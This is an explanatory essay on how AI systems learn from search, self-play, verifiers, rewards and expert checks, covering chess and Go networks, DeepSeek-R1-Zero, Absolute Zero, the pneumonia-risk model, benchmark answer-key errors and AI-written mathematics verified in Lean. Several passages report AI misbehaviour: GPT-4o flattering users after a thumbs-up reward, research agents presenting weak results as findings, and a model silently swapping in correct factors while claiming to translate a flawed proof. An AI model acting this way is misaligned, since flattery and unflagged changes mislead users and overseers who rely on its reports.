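### A chess network without chess rules

A system can also learn from another program's computation without doing any search of its own. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first published under the title "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", trained a transformer in this way:

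1. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, which gave them about 530 million positions.
2. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.
3. The network learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% each estimate fell into.
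4. To play, a program has the network score every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected value.

Nobody wrote the rules of chess or the value of a queen into the 270-million-parameter network, but the surrounding program uses the rules to list the legal moves. The program also needs a workaround to avoid draws by repetition, because the network's input is only the current position.

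Most of the chess knowledge came through the labels. A label with 128 possible values conveys at most 7 bits, so the whole set could contain up to 107 billion bits. The results of the same 10 million games, each a win, draw or loss, would contain at most 16 million bits. Stockfish's labels depended on its hand-designed search and on the human chess heuristics that had shaped its own training data. Human players also contributed, because their games determined which positions the new network saw.

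The network learned an approximation of Stockfish's judgement that works in new positions. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in its training data.

The network's rating depends on its opponents. In fast games on Lichess, it was rated 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Stockfish, running at the speed used to produce the labels, was rated 2,713 against programs. For this reason, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls such networks "masters" rather than "grandmasters".

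Developers do not need Stockfish's labels to train a network that plays chess well without search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela Chess Zero's value network, trained through self-play, earned a rating of 2,418 without search, compared with 2,299 for their own network. The two networks differ in design, and Leela's also receives the earlier moves of the game, so the training data alone does not explain the gap. Adding search during play raised Leela's rating to 2,858.

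Chess knowledge can even come from general text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, reached a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess when given the moves so far in standard notation, well below the specialised networks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words.

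### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned first from human text and then by trial and error. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. The only instructions in the prompt were to reason before answering and to mark where the reasoning and the answer began and ended.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A verifier, which is a program that decides whether an output is correct, compared mathematical answers with a reference answer and ran computer programs on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for using the right format. The training method, called GRPO, then compared each response with the others in its group:

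Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose correct responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question.

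DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 15,000 logic problems and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. Chemistry made up 46.5% of the science questions, or about 10,000. DeepSeek's developers did not need to know how to answer the chemistry questions, but someone had to write them and mark the correct options. The developers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct.

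The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The finished model scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, so the verifier checked about 5.3 million responses. At one bit per check, this provided about as much information as the game results in AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no simulator or tree search, but it started with a model that had already learned from trillions of tokens and could solve some of the problems.

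During training, the model's responses became longer, and it began to use "wait" more often when checking its work. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment". But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found similar passages in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek itself concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

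### Absolute Zero

DeepSeek still needed people to write questions and answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the model write its own. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the input 5 and the output 13. The solver gets one of three kinds of task:

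- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program produce the given output.
- Induction: write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs.

A Python interpreter runs the programs to establish the correct answers and check the solver's responses. The solver earns a reward for being correct. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds, but the proposer earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. For a task solved in two of eight attempts, the proposer therefore earns 0.75. This encourages it to propose tasks that the solver finds hard but can sometimes solve.

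Although the training tasks were all about programs, the system's average score on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 points with a version specialised in code. Averaged over coding and mathematics, the best version scored 1.8 points higher than earlier systems trained by reinforcement learning on human-written questions.

"Zero" in the name refers only to the data for this stage. The Qwen models had already learned from human text, and the effect of reinforcement learning depended on which model it started from. The code model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Larger code models also gained more overall, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

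| System | Records it started from | Source of training tasks | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Its own games | The rules of Go |
| Searchless chess network | None | Positions from human games | Stockfish's search |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens of text | Mostly exam and contest questions | Reference answers and program tests |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | The Qwen models' pretraining text | The model itself | A Python interpreter |

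### New abilities or existing ones

DeepSeek's model could already solve about one AIME problem in six before reinforcement learning. The training may have created new abilities, or it may have made the model use existing ones more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

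1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is 1%, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, limits what the trained model can solve. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's worked solutions, did introduce new ways of reasoning.

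The formula for the advantage suggests why reinforcement learning might have this limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that all the responses in a group tend to fail on the hardest problems, so the model gets no reward to learn from on the problems it cannot yet solve. They tested five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Another procedure used a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the student could solve, followed by reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points above the base models.

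The improvement therefore came with knowledge from another model. But pass@256 is a rough measure of what a model can do, because a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually count as unsolved. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic work, in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues traced the improvement to individual tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised the single-attempt accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

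| Who chose the tokens | Accuracy in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Base model, beginning with "Alright" and using its own first choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Forcing a single opening word recovered about a third of the gain, which suggests that the base model already had some of the ability. The rest depended on choices that the base model would not have made by itself and that affected everything after them. With the replacements, the average solution grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's.

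The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning had thus made the model more accurate but its attempts less varied. The main experiment used one small model and competition mathematics, so it provides little evidence about much longer training on larger models.

The dispute is partly about how often a starting model must succeed before it counts as already having an ability. Some chance of success is not enough, since even an untrained network gives a tiny probability to every correct proof, and a random Go player could in principle play a master's game by luck. The success rate also affects whether the model can learn from experience. In Go, one side wins every game even if both play at random, so self-play provides a learning signal from the beginning. But a model that writes random text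 would almost never solve an AIME problem, so the verifier would have almost nothing to reward. Pretraining makes success common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### The era of experience

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and its successors, and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should depend much less on human text. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they propose that agents learn from the consequences of their own actions, keep learning for months or years, and use internal simulations called world models to predict what their actions will do. They expect experience to far outgrow the human data used to train today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

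Their argument is persuasive where people do not yet know the answer. Text records people's discoveries and their mistakes, and training a model to predict it does not reward the model for being right where the writers were wrong. An agent can discover by acting that a common belief is false. Its supply of data also grows as it improves, because a better agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games.

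Sutton also objects to training a model once and then leaving it unchanged. On the page for *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he and his former student Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of it will be an approximation that needs constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

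Learning from experience does not have to rely on rewards alone, which can be rare in the real world. A robot that predicts what its camera will show next gets a detailed correction every time it is wrong, just as a language model does when it predicts the next token. World models can learn from these corrections, so Turing's point about rewards is a less serious problem for this programme than it seems.

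A stronger objection is that systems that learn from experience may still need human data to start. Silver told *WIRED* that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, according to Folha PE's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner both needed a pretrained model to get started, which suggests that the shortcut is very valuable. Unlike fuel, text isn't used up, so a developer can accept that experience will become the main source of improvement and still begin with human text. The Decoder notes that many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, think language models can achieve a lot.

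Sutton's objection to synthetic data is also stronger in some domains than in others. A chess simulator follows the game's exact rules, and a Python interpreter gives a program's actual output, so the data they produce contain no errors about the game or the language. In medicine or economics, a simulator leaves out much of what matters, and an agent trained in it may learn to exploit the omissions. Real experience avoids that problem, but it is slower to gather, and mistakes can hurt people.

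Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company aiming to build a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. In June 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. By September it was valued at $5 billion and had added six "cofounders" (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, 2026). One is Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the learned reinforcement learning rule. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

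These announcements describe aims, money, computers and staff, but they do not yet provide evidence that a system can acquire broad knowledge of the world without human records. The strongest public results without such records still come from games, where a program can supply the rules and the score.

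## The knowledge needed to set goals and check results

Developers who want a system to learn medicine or law from its own attempts first have to decide what counts as success and how to detect it, because neither field has a score like a game's.

Producing a good answer, stating what makes an answer good, and recognising a good answer take different knowledge. A patient can say what a treatment should achieve, such as letting her climb stairs again, without knowing which drug would do it or whether her diagnosis is right. A radiologist may spot a suspicious shadow on a scan without being able to state a rule for finding one. An examiner with an answer key can mark calculations he could not do himself.

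Learning mainly removes the need for developers to know how to produce answers. People still have to set the goal and provide a way to check results, unless the rules of the task already define the goal and determine the winner, as they do in Go.

### How hard it is to check an answer

The table ranks five tasks by how hard it is to get a trustworthy check.

| Task | What does the checking | What a good result leaves open |
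|---|---|---|
| Winning a game of Go | A program that applies the scoring rules | Nothing about who won |
| Writing a program | Unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Writing a formal proof | A proof checker, which examines every step | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Diagnosing an illness | Further tests, a second physician, the course of the illness | What would have happened under different treatment |
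| Writing a research paper | Specialists in the question, and later research | Whether the finding is true, new and important |

A proof checker is more conclusive than unit tests because an accepted proof covers every case. Formal proofs are harder because someone first has to write the argument, with no gaps, in a language the checker can process. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős with an 18-page proof. The formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

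Diagnosis and research lack a program that can give the verdict. The evidence may take years to arrive, and experts may disagree about it.

### Making a reward where no score exists

An expert can teach a language model most directly by writing a complete answer. The model learns to predict this demonstration token by token, as it learned from text in pretraining. Demonstrations require people who can do the task well themselves.

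Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one. In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answer A 2 points and answer B 1 point, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B because, as in pretraining, the loss is larger when the model gave less probability to what happened. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score millions of new answers without the raters. OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

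Raters can reward only the differences they notice. If one answer is fluent but recommends a dangerous dose, and another is clumsy but correct, a rater who knows no pharmacology will probably choose the fluent one. The reward model then learns to score such answers higher.

A rubric lets experts write down what a rater should look for. For a question from a 60-year-old man with chest pain, a physician might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once and 4 for asking when the pain began, and take away 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. An answer that meets only the first criterion would earn 10 of 14 points, or 71%. Another language model can score the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, works this way, and 262 physicians helped write its 48,562 criteria. Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training.

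Rubrics bring back part of the difficulty that held up expert systems, because specialists again have to put their knowledge into words. But their job is easier than that of MYCIN's physicians, because they only have to describe what a good answer contains, and the model learns how to reach one.

Developers can also build a training environment, a simulated workplace with its own tools, files and tasks. An environment for bookkeeping might contain 200 invoices, two of which are the same bill with different invoice numbers, and a program that checks the final balance. The check is automatic, but the developers need a bookkeeper's knowledge of which mistakes occur in real accounts. Without it, they may build an environment that contains only easy tasks.

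This work employs many specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models for its systems to learn from. In the same month Mercor, a company that recruits such people for AI laboratories, said it had more than 30,000 contractors. These figures cover only one project and one supplier, and Mercor's figure is self-reported, so the total number of experts at any laboratory remains unclear. But they show that developers who lack banking expertise can train a system for banking if their company can pay bankers to help.

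### Rewards that miss the goal

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that recognises leap years. The reward is the share of the ten years from 2021 to 2030 that the program classifies correctly. A program that calls every year divisible by four a leap year gets all ten right, so changing it during training could not raise the reward.

The program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The developer could test every year from 1901 to 2099 without finding the error, because the only year in that range divisible by 100 is 2000, which is a leap year. Someone who knows the rule for centuries could find the error with one test.

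OpenAI had a similar problem with a much vaguer goal. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

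The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. A thumbs-up measures whether a person likes an answer when they read it. A counsellor or doctor could have pointed out that people often like being agreed with even when it is bad for them, and could have suggested test conversations in which a good adviser would object.

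### The pneumonia model

A model can also predict its data very well and still be dangerous to act on. The best-known example comes from a large American project on machine learning in healthcare in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes its data with a newer method.

The project's aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who do not need to be in hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

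The researchers also tried a method that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than other patients'. A hospital that followed the model's advice might have sent them home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

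An example with invented numbers shows how the records made the model's predictions misleading. Suppose 25 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5 die with intensive care. The records reflect the lower rate because hardly any of these patients stayed at home. A model that learns from the records correctly predicts a death rate of 5%, less than half the rate of about 11% for all pneumonia patients.

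The usual test, on patients left out of the training data, would not expose the danger. Those patients come from the same hospitals, where staff also sent people with asthma to intensive care, so the asthma rule makes the predictions more accurate. Recognising the problem required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which the patients' recorded features did not include. Caruana and colleagues thank two physicians for help with the data and the model, but do not say who first explained the pattern.

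The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing as the rules. They could have dealt with asthma by removing it from the data, but they had no practical way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, the networks might have advised against admitting them. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

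Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a more flexible method to data on 14,199 of the project's patients, described by 46 features. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features, so a person can inspect each part alone. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

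In the curves, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive treatment. In a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the networks of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-learning method had not produced rules about either.

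Another curve showed how staff had filled in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever they considered the rate normal or had not measured it. A developer who did not know the normal range for a pulse could easily have missed this.

Finding the asthma error does not fully repair the model. Setting the asthma term to zero makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, but asthma raises the risk for patients who stay at home. The data cannot show by how much, and leaving patients untreated to find out would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts redraw the curve by hand, which adds a built-in rule to a learned model.

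Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. In slides from 2022, Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients normally receive. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. Predictions that are right for the insurer can be dangerous when the hospital uses them, and nothing in the training data shows which use is intended.

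### When the answer key is wrong

Developers who lack expertise in a domain often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. FrontierMath, for example, contains very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct, so no mathematician has to read the solution.

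According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Among the 50 hardest, it corrected 12 and removed 7. Before the update, a model could have received no credit for a correct answer, or received credit for matching a wrong one.

The experts who wrote the problems were working near the limit of their abilities, where mistakes are hard to avoid and few other people can find them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People checked the flags before Epoch released the corrected set. Once models can find mistakes in the answer key, a disagreement between a model and the key no longer shows which is wrong.

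Even a correct answer key gives little information about why an answer failed. A programming contest judge reports that a program's output was wrong, but the cause might be a typo or an approach that could not work. For *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), medallists from international programming contests classified every problem and went through the models' failed programs line by line. They found that models did well on problems that mainly required careful coding but struggled with subtle algorithms and problems that split into many cases. The models also often justified wrong answers confidently.

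Without outside tools, the best model at the time solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on its first attempt. Those scores are out of date, since NVIDIA's system outscored the best human contestant on the 2026 olympiad problems. The method is still useful because a developer who knows only the score cannot tell whether a model needs better coding practice or better ideas.

### Research that the original authors rejected

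Research papers are harder to check than contest programs because much of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, and so knew most about the questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

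The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the evidence did not support the conclusions. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets, and presented these weak negative results as findings.

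The two agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. These reviews raised many of the problems the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. The reviewers could recognise a bad paper, but their feedback did not give the agents the knowledge they needed to improve it enough.

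Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and got similar results, though stronger models have appeared since.

Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias but would be much noisier. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer could submit many AI-written papers, announce the one that got in and not mention the rest.

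### What a proof checker settles

The shortage of reviewers seems to be less of a problem in mathematics, because a proof checker can establish that an argument is valid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed results on 372 research problems or groups of related problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

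Without a formal check, even plausible proofs can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that specialists later found a mistake in one proof OpenAI had been confident about. The October manuscripts had similar problems. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them after a day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

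A proof checker such as Lean would reject an argument that depended on a sign error. If Lean accepts a proof without extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from its definitions, even if the proof looks strange. To trust the theorem, a mathematician needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

An expert still needs to check the formal statements, because a statement can differ from what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since natural numbers cannot be negative. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − 5 is at least 0 for every natural number n, although most readers would call that false for n = 2. Such a mismatch is much harder to spot in a research problem whose definitions fill several pages. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that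 nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

Nor does a Lean proof certify the paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, namely that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof rewrites p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. Setting x to 0 exposes the mistake, because p(0) is 1 while the product is −1. The correct form is (x + 1)(x − 1)².

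The researchers asked the model to translate this argument into Lean code that the checker would accept. The model used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the code. A developer who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would count this as a success, even though the model had not translated the argument and the user's mistake remained. School algebra is enough to notice the change here, but very few people may be able to notice one like it in research mathematics.

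Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026, which says that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. At one point, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5. At another point, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

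They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve for all programs. This result applies to methods that must work for every text, so a specialist can still compare one paper with its Lean code.

The mismatch probably does not undermine the main Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The theorem may therefore hold, but the written explanation, which other mathematicians would learn from, still needs ordinary review.

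A valid proof also may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, explained that "open" only meant that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A proof checker could not have caught this mistake, because it checks a proof's logic and not whether the result has already been published.

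Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. One of the October manuscripts presents a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. It has a Lean proof, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper unclear and full of references to earlier work, with no explanation of how it used them.

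AI models may now pose some of the questions as well as answer them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. These problems were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the model did pose the problems, mathematicians still have to decide which results matter.

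Review of the October manuscripts is slow. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which were the majority. At the end of November, Infobae still cited his October estimate rather than a completed review.

By then OpenAI had announced more results for experts to check. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the group checking and explaining it includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. The claimed disproof comes with Lean code. Five physicists are examining another result, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical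 foundations of particle physics, before OpenAI releases it.

OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel has recommended against giving selected people early access in this way, partly because the choice of reviewers can be biased and their reputations can make the results seem more credible. It would prefer laboratories to publish results openly with Lean proofs, explain how they chose the problems, and pay for experts to analyse what the models have found.

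## What developers know about a system that taught itself

An expert can check a proof or a diagnosis without knowing anything about the system that produced it. Developers can understand four separate things about the system itself, as AlphaZero shows.

| What developers may understand | Question they can then answer | Example from AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | How did the parameters get their values? | The loss, the search and the schedule of self-play |
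| Behaviour | What will the system do in a given situation? | Which reply it prefers to a standard opening |
| Internal workings | Which calculations lead from the input to the output? | Whether the network works out the opponent's threats, and in which layers |
| Domain | Is the output good, and why? | Whether the preferred reply gives Black an equal game |

AlphaZero's developers understood its training procedure very well because they wrote it, but they could not work out from it what the finished program would play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compares how networks from four training runs, each started from different random numbers, replied to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Two networks gave a probability of more than 85% to the traditional reply, a pawn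 move that challenges the bishop. The other two gave more than 88% to the Berlin defence, which brings out Black's other knight. Someone who knew every line of the training code would still have had to train each network to find out which reply would get the higher probability.

The code does not show whether the Berlin defence is good, either. Players long considered it slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, made it fashionable. McGrath and colleagues, who include Kramnik, see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. Developers also cannot tell from the training procedure how a network arrives at its preference, because many internal calculations can produce the same move.

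In 1950, Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing had little evidence for this, since he had taught his experimental "child machine" only a few things. Researchers can now study the question in trained networks. Chess suits this work because people have spent centuries naming its concepts.

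### How a probe works

The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers. Each layer turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers, called activations, and nobody gave any of these numbers a meaning. A probe is a small, separate formula that tries to read a concept from them. McGrath and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Choose a concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and write a program that computes it from the position.
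2. Run the network on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and record one layer's activations along with the correct value of the concept.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the concept, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Test the formula on 30,000 new positions.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training.

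For a concept with a numerical value, the score is

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe's error is 1, the probe's r² is 0.75. A perfect probe has an r² of 1.

A formula with thousands of weights can fit meaningless patterns, so McGrath and colleagues ran two controls. They trained one probe to predict random numbers and another to predict each concept directly from the network's input, to show what the network's calculations had added.

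These calculations cannot add information about the position, because the input already describes the whole board. A complex enough probe could work out every concept from the input by itself, much as a chess engine does, so the probe has to be simple. If a simple probe succeeds on a layer's activations but fails on the input, the network has put the concept into a form that is easy to use.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

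As AlphaZero trained, probes could read many human concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that used hand-written rules, with an r² above 0.75. Threats of checkmate became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network's calculations include at least the opponent's next move.

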